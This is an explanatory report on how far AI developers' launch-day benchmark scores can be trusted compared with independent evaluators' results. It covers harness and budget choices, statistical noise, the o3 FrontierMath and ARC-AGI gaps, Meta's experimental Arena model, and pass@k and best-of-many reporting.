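# How reliable are AI developers' capability claims, and what do independent hosts and evaluators add?

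## What does a launch-day score measure, and who produces it?

When a company releases an AI model, it normally publishes a table of test scores with the announcement. Each score is a capability claim, a public statement of what the model can do. Journalists repeat the scores the same day, and customers use them to compare models. Outside organisations then run their own tests, and their results often differ somewhat from the developer's, partly because of what a score is.

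A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the results, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right. The simplest benchmarks consist of questions. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The questions are hard. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with doctorates get 65% right and skilled non-experts 34%, even with web access. The model receives a question with four options and writes one answer, and a program checks the chosen letter against the answer key.

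Today's models score close to the maximum on this test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its flagship model of September 2026, reports a score of 96.0%. This is a first-party score, because the model's developer measured and published it. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs benchmarks on other companies' models, got 96.3% at one setting of the same model and 96.1% at another. These are third-party scores, because someone other than the developer measured them. Each question counts for about half a percentage point, so the first-party and third-party scores differ by less than one question.

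An agentic benchmark sets the model a job that takes many steps with tools, such as repairing software or operating a computer. A model working in this way is an agent. It changes its surroundings as it goes, and so, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, an early mistake can spoil the steps that follow. (Anthropic develops the Claude models.)

The standard example is *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which collected 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and had models write changes to resolve them. At first, each model received the report and a selection of files and wrote its fix in a single attempt. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96%. Later testers gave models software that let them open files, run code and try again.

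OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators to publish a cleaner subset, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened the tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests, leaving 500. According to Anthropic, models' scores on these tasks rose from 40% to over 80% within a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks and collects their results, now labels SWE-bench Verified flawed. It is a poor guide to the newest models, but it is a good benchmark to learn from because its workings are public.

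### One repair, from prompt to pass

*Understanding AI Benchmarks*, an essay on how to read launch posts, describes a score as a function of the model, its settings, the harness and the scoring. For agentic tests, it helps to add the execution environment and the model host. Together these form a configuration, and the score applies to the whole configuration.

The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and limits. The inference budget is the computation the model may use on a task: its reasoning effort, the tokens (fragments of words) it reads and writes, the time and the number of attempts. The execution environment is the computer on which the agent's commands run. The model host is whoever runs the model on their machines and answers requests to it.

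One of the 500 repairs is to kernS, a function in the Python algebra library SymPy. A user reports that the function crashes on (2*x)/(x-1), because the code uses a variable before giving it a value. Suppose an agent attempts this task in the configuration that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes.

The evaluator first starts a container, a sealed-off Linux system that holds the SymPy code as it was before the repair. The container has no network connection, and Epoch AI deletes the project history that follows the bug report because it contains the human solution.

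The harness then writes a prompt containing the user's report, a description of the repository, the token budget, an instruction to leave the existing tests alone, and the available tools, which let the model run shell commands, view and edit files, and apply patches. The harness sends the prompt to the model host, which runs a particular version of the model at a particular reasoning effort and returns some reasoning and a command. The harness runs the command in the container, adds the output and a reminder of the remaining budget, and sends everything back to the host. A typical agent would first reproduce the crash, then open the file, change the faulty lines and run the example again. Each turn is a new request to the host, so a fault at the host can affect any turn.

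Epoch AI caps the budget at 2 million tokens of new reading and writing, plus 20 million tokens of rereading the conversation so far. A model that exceeds either limit must submit its work as it stands. This rarely happens unless a model gets stuck in a loop.

Finally, the evaluator runs tests that the agent has never seen. One group failed before the human repair and must now pass. For kernS, the new test checks that the function returns the correct expression for the input in the bug report. A second group passed before and must still pass, to show that the change has broken nothing else. If both groups pass, the evaluator records a success. The published score is the share of successes among the tasks run. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks, because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines. The score doesn't take into account how the agent found the fix or the style of the code.

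### What a model's name leaves out

A launch table reports only a model's name and a number, and the name may not identify which model answered. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model under two names, with stronger safeguards on Fable. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when outsiders tested an earlier version, Claude Fable 5, it refused some prompts, and others went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This is why Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* carries the longer label "Max, Default Fallback". "Max" is the reasoning effort, and "Default Fallback" refers to the substitute model.

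The effort setting affects cost as well as the score. At maximum effort, Fable 5.2 generated 275 million tokens on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a collection of several benchmarks, compared with a median of 72.8 million for comparable models. Each task took about 44 minutes and cost $26.54. The score also depends on the number of attempts allowed. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software, in one attempt, and 99.2% within four. Either figure is a fair measure of how much Astra can solve, provided the number of attempts is reported with it.

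The harness and the scoring rule deserve the same suspicion. SWE-bench has one leaderboard for complete systems of any design and another, "Bash Only", for comparing the models themselves, since changing the harness can change a score even when the model stays the same. Epoch AI once recorded a score of 15% on GPQA Diamond for an older model, Yi-34B-Chat, although blind guessing would give 25%. The model had often failed to put its answer in the required format, and the scoring rule gave no points for those answers.

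Benchmarks also change between versions. Claude Fable 5.1 led Astra by 65.7 to 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, which OpenAI included in its Astra announcement. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gives version 5 scores of 57 for Astra and 49 for Fable 5.1. The settings may have changed as well, so the new version may not explain the whole reversal. If both pairs of scores were labeled only "Intelligence Index", readers would draw opposite conclusions from them about which model was ahead.

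### Two kinds of independent host

People use "host" for two different roles. The model host, described above, serves the model. A test host keeps the test questions, runs the test and publishes the scores. Each may or may not be independent of the developer, so there are four combinations.

| | The developer runs the test | An outsider runs the test |
|---|---|---|
| The developer serves the model | OpenAI tests Astra in its own research environment | Epoch AI tests OpenAI's models through OpenAI's interface |
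| Another company serves the model | A developer tests the copy of its model that a cloud provider runs | Epoch AI tests the open-weight model GLM-4.6 on several companies' servers |

The top right is the usual arrangement for a closed model, whose parameters the developer does not release. The outsider chooses the prompt, the harness and the scoring rule, and decides whether to publish a disappointing result. But the answers still come from the developer's machines, and the outsider largely has to trust the developer about what is running there.

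An independent model host removes that dependence. Such hosts are easiest to find for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run, but closed models have them too. OpenAI, for example, offers Astra through Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. Using an independent host can make a score less accurate, since the host may serve the model badly. Epoch AI found that the hosts it tried were noticeably worse at serving a newer model than at serving established models. The bottom left of the table, where a developer tests its model on an independent host, seems to be rare at launch, because a developer has little reason to use someone else's machines when it has its own.

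A third-party benchmark is a test written by outsiders, whereas a third-party score is a result measured by someone other than the model's developer. Less than an hour after Anthropic's announcement, Franzen (2026) wrote of new high scores on "third-party benchmarks" in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Outsiders may well have written those tests, but the phrase doesn't establish who ran them, and an hour is very little time for anyone without early access. A developer's announcement can also include third-party scores. OpenAI's table for Astra includes results from Artificial Analysis and scores that OpenAI itself measured for Anthropic's models on a medical benchmark. An outside organisation may also publish scores it did not measure. Epoch AI, for example, publishes its own runs alongside results from other leaderboards and gives the source of each.

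### From early access to outside runs

Outsiders begin testing a model before the public hears of it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists the British government's AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR as evaluators with early access to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. Google worked with the US government to test Gemini 4 Carbon before release, then opened the model to cyber defenders first. Selected customers also get early access. The Astra announcement includes praise from the software company Cognition, the trading firm Jane Street and the legal-AI company Harvey, which had all tried the model on their own work. The version early testers see may differ from the one the public gets.

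On launch day, the developer publishes a table of scores. OpenAI's table for Astra has about forty rows and includes five other models, though many of the rivals' scores are missing. According to the small print, OpenAI reports the highest score at any effort level. It ran its own models in a research environment or through its programming interface, where the output may differ slightly from what ChatGPT users see. On one coding benchmark, it added instructions about writing clean code. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models explore unfamiliar puzzle environments, it used its own harness with two changed settings. Several rows report internal tests, for which OpenAI is the developer, model host and test host.

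Some outside results appear almost as soon as a model is announced. Vals AI's home page, *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the date 30 September 2026, the day Google announced the model. This suggests that Vals AI, which runs all its evaluations itself, either had access beforehand or ran the tests very quickly.

Others necessarily take longer. Arena ranks models by the votes of users who compare anonymous answers, so a new model can't appear until it has enough votes. Fable 5.2 entered the overall ranking in seventh place in the week of 16 to 22 November, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Arena's ranking reflects what users prefer, so it can't be used to directly check a score for repairing software. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) published results on their own benchmark of 206 professional tasks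 in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* on 26 November, 17 days after the launch. They called Fable 5.2 smart but expensive, and ranked it below GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first and was missing from the comparisons that Hindustan Times printed at the launch. The developer's figures are therefore the fullest available for much of the time that a model is in the news.

### Who relies on the early figures

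Chan, an AI safety researcher, observed in 2024 that people use launch figures to decide which laboratory is ahead and often which model to use, and in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* advised them to be more sceptical. The audience has since widened. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports Claude's move into first place to business readers, and calls Artificial Analysis's index the independent scorecard that both Anthropic and Google cite. Some people bet on benchmark results in prediction markets. The scores matter to investors too. Fable 5.2 appeared shortly before Anthropic's expected stock-market debut, and Hindustan Times presented the scores as momentum for the debut.

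A developer has strong commercial reasons to show its model at its best, and it controls most of the test configuration. But Chan considered outright fraud rare and specific claims about benchmark performance almost always correct. He thought readers go wrong by relying on headlines and comparing results that aren't comparable. Developers also publish some results in which their model loses. In OpenAI's own table, Astra scores 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, while Fable 5.1 scores 65.0%.

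Developers can also have an incentive to want low scores, because some tests measure danger. OpenAI adopted SWE-bench partly to judge whether its models were becoming dangerously autonomous. Chan gives the example of OpenAI's study of whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological weapon. Access to the model improved students' performance on three of five stages and experts' on all five. OpenAI treated the stages as separate hypotheses, which called for a stricter statistical threshold, and reported no significant effect. Chan objects that the stages were parts of one task and that the combined improvements were significant.

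## How far do developers' scores differ from independent ones?

On question-and-answer tests, a developer's score is usually within a few points of an independent one, and is more often higher than lower. There is much less evidence for agentic tests. The most carefully controlled comparison covers a single test and eight models. Other comparisons cover many benchmarks, but it is harder to be sure that the scores they compare measure the same thing.

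### Eight models on one test

Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, with its own measurements. For each developer, it used the best model it had tested among those released between 2023 and 2025.

| Model | Published score | Independent score | Difference | Standard error of the independent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
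| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

To judge whether a gap between two scores was more than chance, Epoch AI divided it by the standard error of its own score, which is the typical size of the chance error in that score. For Llama 4 Maverick, the gap of 2.8 points is exactly one standard error. Chance alone produces a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors about 5% of the time, and researchers conventionally call a gap that large statistically significant. None of the eight gaps came near that size. Epoch AI concluded that most developers' scores match its own closely and that systematic overestimation is rare. It also found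 no evidence that developers inflated their scores by having the model answer each question many times and counting only the most common answer.

Mistral had not published a GPQA score for the model in the last row of the table, so Epoch AI used an outside evaluator's figure that Mistral had endorsed. That row is therefore weak evidence about developers' own scores. The developer's score is higher than the independent one in six of the other seven rows, and across all seven, developers' scores average 1.1 points higher.

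### How much chance can explain

Suppose a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, and scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its average score per question is p. A right answer lies 1 − p above that average and a wrong one lies p below it, so the average squared distance, called the variance, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Adding up n independent questions multiplies the variance by n, and dividing the total by n to get the final score divides the variance by n². That leaves p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is the square root:

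√(p(1 − p)/n)

GPT-5's published score of 85.7% on 198 questions has a standard error of √(0.857 × 0.143 / 198), or about 2.5 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 81% to 91%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that the formula treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions, and that the interval is for the score the model would get on the whole pool.

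With errors this large, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that two scores are equal. Epoch AI's test could only have detected a gap of more than 4.3 points for GPT-5, and more than 6.3 points for Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1. If every published score had been three points above Epoch AI's, the test would still have found no significant difference for any of the eight. The pattern across the models is suggestive but hardly conclusive, because if each of the seven developers were equally likely to report a score above or below Epoch AI's, there would still be about a 6% chance that at least six would report a higher one.

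The test is also too forgiving because it allows for noise from the choice of questions, even though both parties used the same 198. If those questions happen to suit GPT-5, they raise both OpenAI's score and Epoch AI's, so they can't explain a gap between the two. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this data noise and distinguishes it from prediction noise, which arises because a model gives different answers to the same question on different occasions. Only prediction noise matters when two parties give the same model the same questions under the same settings, but Epoch AI's standard errors include both.

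The published figures allow a rough estimate of the prediction noise in GPT-5's score. By the formula above, a single run at 84.5% has a standard error of 2.6 points. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on this test and averages the results, which cuts prediction noise to a quarter but doesn't change data noise. It reports a standard error of 2.2 points for GPT-5. If GPT-5 had the usual 16 runs, the two standard errors imply prediction noise of about 1.4 points in a single run and 0.3 in the average.

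Whether the gap is significant also depends on how many runs OpenAI used. A single run of 198 questions can't produce 85.7%, since 169 correct answers make 85.4% and 170 make 85.9%, so OpenAI probably averaged several. The 1.2-point gap would be about 1.4 standard errors with three runs, which isn't significant, and about 2.5 with 16 runs, which is. Even a significant gap would show only that the two configurations performed differently. The calculation doesn't apply to every row, because the standard errors for Opus 4.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are about what a single run would give.

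Some gaps are clearly too large to be due to chance. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. It attributes the gap to evaluation settings but can't tell which ones, because testers often don't report the prompt or the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. The eight-model comparison leaves out this case because it includes only one model per developer and uses Opus 4.1 for Anthropic.

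Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the scaffold, the run and the exact checkpoint (the saved version of the model). That much variation would account for every difference in the table above.

Scores on GPQA Diamond are now so high that developers' and independent results have little room to differ. OpenAI's score for GPT-6 Astra is within one question of Artificial Analysis's, as described earlier, but a model that scores 96% gets only about eight questions wrong, so a more helpful prompt can't add much. Close agreement was more informative when models scored 70%.

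### When several organisations report a score

Few benchmarks have as many scores from both developers and independent evaluators as GPQA Diamond. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, as of June 2026. For 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs in the data, only one party had reported a score, so there was no other party's score to check it against.

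The one party reporting a result is often a third party rather than the developer. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, 95.5% of the 401 models had only third-party scores, 1.5% had only first-party scores and 3% had both. OpenAI reported 13% of GPT-5's 213 results across all benchmarks. The 98.2% figure therefore measures how rarely a second party repeats a test, and it is much higher than the share of results reported only by the developer.

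Reuel and colleagues flagged a divergence when scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range, which is five points on a test scored from 0 to 100%. They found divergence in 7.2% of the pairs with more than one reporting party, and in 94 of 181 "metric groups" reported by more than one organisation (51.9%). The paper presents the two figures as equivalent, although they have very different denominators.

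About 900 pairs, or 1.8% of the total, have more than one reporting party, and 7.2% of these (about 65) diverge on at least one metric. The 51.9% figure counts each metric separately and covers only the 181 groups in which at least two organisations published scores for the same metric. Those groups can belong to at most 181 pairs, so about four-fifths of the 900 pairs appear to have no metric on which the organisations can be compared. The organisations might, for example, have reported different parts of the same benchmark. The 7.2% figure seems to count all these pairs as not diverging. The 51.9% figure is therefore a better guide to how often comparable scores disagree, but it comes from a small sample.

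The threshold also ignores chance error, so it flags some meaningless differences and misses some real ones. Miller gives an example in which the questions range evenly from very easy to very hard for the model, and prediction noise makes up two-thirds of the variance. On a 164-question test of this kind, two runs of the same model with the same setup would differ by more than five points about a quarter of the time. On a 5,000-question test, a four-point difference would be almost five standard errors, yet fall below the threshold.

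A divergence also doesn't show which party's score was higher, or even whether one of the parties was the developer. On MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%, and neither developed the model. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different ones. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, range from 84.7% on LLM Stats, a website that collects developers' own figures, to 98.9% from Artificial Analysis. If the lower score came from OpenAI, the independent score was about 14 points higher.

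Some apparent disagreements may be errors in matching names. Sources use different names for the same model or benchmark, so Reuel and colleagues wrote software to match them. When they checked samples of 200 names by hand, the software was right for 98.3% of the models and 86.7% of the metrics, but only 77.4% of the benchmarks. A wrong match can make scores on two different benchmarks look like conflicting scores on one.

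Readers usually can't trace a disagreement to its cause. For an ordinary test, Reuel and colleagues looked for two basic settings, the temperature and the maximum output length. In 180 pairs with scores from both the developer and an outsider, the developers' records filled in 0.0% of these fields and the outsiders' 16.6%. Some fields may be blank because the database recorded a score without its footnotes, so the blanks don't prove that developers disclosed nothing.

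Agentic benchmarks had the highest share of results reported only by the developer, at 15.1%, compared with 12.5% for general benchmarks and 0.8% for safety benchmarks. An agentic test also needs a record of how the evaluator planned the run and what limits it set, but both fields were blank for every agentic result in the collection.

Developers could fill some of this gap by commissioning outside tests, but few do. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. To compare their models with rivals, developers reran the rival models under a common setup in eight reports and copied at least some of the rivals' scores from other reports in 22. Copied scores reflect another developer's settings, so a lead of two or three points over a rival may come from differences in how the two developers ran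 the test.

### How large is the bias?

In *Close, But How Close?*, a project for the SPAR research fellowship, Donahue (2026) compared developers' scores with outsiders' scores for the same models on the same benchmarks. Across 194 matched pairs on 15 benchmarks, the developers' scores were higher by an average of 5.0 percentage points (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6). Donahue reports no significant difference between American and Chinese developers.

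This is more than four times the average gap in the GPQA comparison. One reason may be that some of the 15 benchmarks are harder to run the same way twice. Some very large gaps also pull up the average. SPAR's methods page, *How We Built This*, gives the example of MiMo-V2-Flash, which had a published score of 83.7% on GPQA Diamond and an independent score of 83.5%. The page describes this 0.2-point gap as typical of the average bias, which can't be right if the average is 5.0, though it may well be typical of many individual pairs.

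The result depends heavily on how the project matched the scores. A language model grouped the different names for each model and benchmark, and the project then checked whether both parties had used the same model variant, test version and setup. When the sources didn't describe the setup, a language model judged whether the setups matched. Given how many blanks Reuel and colleagues found, it probably did this often.

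SPAR lists other limits. It relied on a single language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to verify matches, and could include only models with both kinds of score. It can't detect whether a developer trained a model on the test questions, which would raise both scores. An audit of the methods identified 27 problems, including a tendency to select reasoning variants of models, rough conversions between scoring scales and arbitrary cut-offs for outliers. The choice of variant could easily distort the average, because if a developer reports a model's score at its highest reasoning effort and the independent score comes from a lower setting, the difference will look like exaggeration.

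The interval of 3.5 to 6.6 points is probably too narrow if it treats the 194 pairs as independent, since many of them share a model or a benchmark. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test. Even tripling it here would leave the lower end of the interval just above zero. Developers' scores therefore probably tend to be higher, but five points is only a rough estimate of the gap. That estimate also combines exaggeration, if there is any, with ordinary differences in settings.

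### Why agentic scores are harder to reproduce

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* points out that every stage of running a benchmark involves choices that can affect the result. GPQA Diamond requires few of these choices, while an agentic benchmark also requires choosing a harness, an execution environment and a budget. Two parties that agree on GPQA Diamond have shown that they can reproduce a result when there is little to set up differently. Much larger gaps can appear when there are more choices, as with OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, which is discussed in the next section.

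Small differences also add up over a long task. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a single failed step ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the task 61% of the time, while one that is right 98% of the time will complete it only 36% of the time. On a test with one step per question, the same two agents would score one point apart. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, so the gap is usually smaller, but a slightly worse tool or a slightly tighter limit can still lower a score by many points.

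Developers and independent evaluators may not run the same tasks. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If a model passes 80% of those, its score on all 500 could be anything from 77.4% to 80.6%, depending on how it does on the other 16. That 3.2-point range is wider than most of the gaps in the GPQA table, and it doesn't include any effect from using different harnesses.

Repeated runs would help separate real differences from chance. Wang compared versions of a model from different points in its training on SWE-bench Verified, and found that data noise (from the choice of tasks) was about a sixth as large as prediction noise (from variation between runs on the same tasks). Averaging 36 runs would cut the total error to about a quarter. But running 500 tasks 36 times would cost about $478,000 at $26.54 per task, which is what Claude Fable 5.2 cost on Artificial Analysis's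 Intelligence Index. Outside evaluators are unlikely to spend that much to check one score.

A second tester often lacks the information to repeat the first test. Two papers can test nominally the same model on the same benchmark and report different scores, leaving readers no way to find out why. This problem prompted Moghadasi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, to rate benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their tests, including the harness, settings, cost and kinds of failure. Four papers on question-and-answer tests averaged 0.66, and eight on agentic tests averaged 0.38. None of the eight reported the cost of running the models, and none fully identified the container image, the exact software environment in which the agent works. Moghadasi did all the scoring alone in a single pass, so the averages are rough.

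## What does the developer choose before it publishes a score?

A developer can work with a new model for months before anyone outside tries it. In that time the developer decides which version to test, how much computation to allow, whether the safeguards stay on, how many attempts count, and which results to publish. These decisions are unavoidable, but each can move a score by many points, and the model customers get may be unable to reproduce the published score. This happened with OpenAI's o3. Outsiders tested o3 both before and after its release, so it is possible to work out some of the reasons.

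### The two scores of o3

OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024, four months before the public could use it. Its most striking claim was about FrontierMath, a set of original, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI built with OpenAI's funding. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve. According to Fortune (2025), o3 scored just over 25%, while earlier models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored less than 2%.

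OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini on 16 April 2025. Two days later, Epoch AI published its own result for o3, which Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, put at about 10%. The smaller model scored higher, at 15 to 19%.

Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's run, so it could only offer possible reasons why the two scores differed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, more computation, or different problems. The benchmark had 180 problems in November 2024, and Epoch AI's later test used 290.

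The change of problems probably can't account for the whole gap. Ten percent of 290 is 29 problems. Even if all 29 were among the original 180, and o3 would also have solved the ten problems that Epoch AI made public and left out of its test, its score would be 39 out of 180, or 22%, which is still below OpenAI's figure.

Computation is a more likely cause. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised its limit tenfold, to a million tokens per problem, because models were increasingly reaching the old one. So in April 2025, o3 probably had about 100,000 tokens per problem, including both what it read and what it wrote.

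A similar gap appeared for o3-mini. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that OpenAI reported it solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt, at high reasoning effort and with a Python tool. Epoch AI measured 11% with its own harness at the same effort. Customers could already use o3-mini, so a threefold gap can apparently arise even when both parties test the same model. OpenAI's figure was for first attempts, so the gap doesn't come from counting the best of several tries either.

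But o3 did change between December and April, and tests on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that people find easy, show how much that could affect its score. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the puzzles, tested o3 on 100 that it keeps private. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the December model scored 75.7% with 6 samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024. Using 1,024 samples took about 172 times as much computation, and ARC Prize estimates that it cost $4,560 per task at retail prices, compared with $26 for 6 samples.

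The released o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). At medium effort, it returned no answer on seven of the 100 puzzles, and these counted as wrong. Even if it had solved all seven, it would have scored only 60%. At high effort, it answered just 37 puzzles, so ARC Prize kept that result off its leaderboard.

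ARC Prize used the same kind of private test set both times, so the drop must come from the model or from how it was run. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model and that customers couldn't get as much computation as the December version had used. OpenAI had also trained the December model on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and said it hadn't trained the released one on them directly. Candid.Technology reported that Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had made the released model cheaper to run and more useful in general. Because these changes came together, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the drop each one caused.

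ARC Prize now calls the December model "o3-preview" and has put a notice above its original results saying that the released model is different. This is a good solution because the old scores remain available and readers are less likely to attribute them to the released model. The episode also shows a limit of third-party scores. ARC Prize measured the December scores itself, but it tested at two levels of computation "at OpenAI's direction", and customers could not buy either level.

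Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Both of o3's FrontierMath scores predate this update, so neither is a very accurate measure of how much mathematics o3 could do.

### Which version of the model

In April 2025, Meta released the parameters of Llama 4 Maverick and entered a different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", on LMArena, the voting site now called Arena. The experimental version rose to second place, and users who tried the public version wondered why it seemed worse than models ranked below it.

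In its response, which Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer. It published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and said it would add the downloadable version to the ranking. Meta denied reports that it had artificially boosted its scores by using an internal version. According to Fortune, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

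The votes were real, and LMArena ranks models by what people like, but nobody could download the model that earned the rank. Under a policy LMArena last updated in September 2025, the leaderboard includes only models that are generally available.

A developer can also change a model after customers have begun using it. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran about a hundred short tests on leading models every day. During a nine-day trial in late July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to get worse within days, and on 29 July OpenAI reported that it had changed the model. The trial was too short to establish that the change caused the drop. Still, a launch score describes the model as it was at launch, and the model keeps its name when the developer changes it.

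### Safeguards and limits

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity skills with its production safeguards switched off. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, which both test whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The public version refuses to write even a demonstration attack, so a security firm that bought Astra at launch because of the 100% score could not have used it for that work. OpenAI planned to loosen the restrictions for defenders within weeks.

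Testing this way makes sense because the score is partly a measure of danger, and a refusal would reveal little about what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards. OpenAI describes both the test condition and the refusals in the text of its announcement, but the score table, the part most likely to circulate on its own, contains only the number.

Safeguards also complicate the comparison with Anthropic's models, because the scores in the Claude Fable 5.1 column come from different configurations. For ExploitGym, the scores in both Fable columns come from Mythos, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, OpenAI ran Fable 5.1 itself and let Claude Opus 5 answer whenever Fable refused. Three biology and chemistry tests have no Fable score because Fable refuses most of the questions.

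The developer also chooses whether to keep the benchmark's time and turn limits, which can affect the score. OpenAI dropped ExploitGym's six-hour limit for its own models and says this made little difference because the models work fast enough.

The limit mattered a great deal on another test. OpenAI built a version of ExploitBench from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, to check that Astra wasn't relying on old flaws it had seen in training. Astra scored 39.0%, about seven times the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5%. But the test stops a model after 300 turns, and Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's score is a little over three times that.

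OpenAI seems to have been unsure which figure to use. Fortune found that the announcement first gave 5.5%, then 11.5%. OpenAI said it was looking into going back to 5.5% because the higher score came from a reasoning level that Sol's customers couldn't buy. The table now gives 5.5%, with a note that describes it as an artefact of the turn limit, which customers using maximum effort wouldn't face. That note is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier explanation.

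### One attempt or several

The simplest way to score a model is pass@1, the chance that it succeeds in a single attempt. The developer can instead report pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a certain task, and the attempts are independent, then it fails all k times with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Majority voting is different. The model answers k times and submits its most common answer, so there is only one submission to mark. The results for three attempts at a yes-or-no question are:

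| Chance of a right answer in one attempt | pass@1 | pass@3 | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 93.6% | 64.8% |
| 40% | 40% | 78.4% | 35.2% |

Voting helps when the right answer is the model's most common one and hurts otherwise. pass@k can only rise as k grows, but it assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt. A benchmark has hidden tests for this, but a customer with four different repairs to the same program may have no easy way to tell which one works.

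On a whole benchmark, extra attempts usually help less than the formula suggests, because some tasks are much harder for the model than others. On SRE-Bench, the reverse-engineering test, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt. If it had the same chance on every task, four attempts would bring it to 96.2%. OpenAI reports 68.7%, so Sol evidently fails some tasks repeatedly.

Even a very hard test begins to look manageable with enough attempts. Epoch AI pooled 127 runs of various models on FrontierMath and found that 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%, had been solved at least once. It called this figure "pass@the-kitchen-sink" and used it to estimate how much of the test was within reach of models at the time. A customer who needs an agent to work every time would want pass^k instead, which is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

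### Publishing the best of many results

Even when every score is for one attempt, a developer can test several versions of a model and publish only the highest score. This inflates the published score even if the versions are equally good.

Suppose that 27 variants all have the same true score μ, and that their measured scores have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard error σ. Each measured score has an 84.1% chance of being below μ + σ, so the chance that all 27 are below it is 0.841^27, or about 1%. The highest score is therefore almost always more than one standard error above the true score. The chance that all 27 are below μ + 2σ is about 54%, and the expected highest score is about μ + 2σ.

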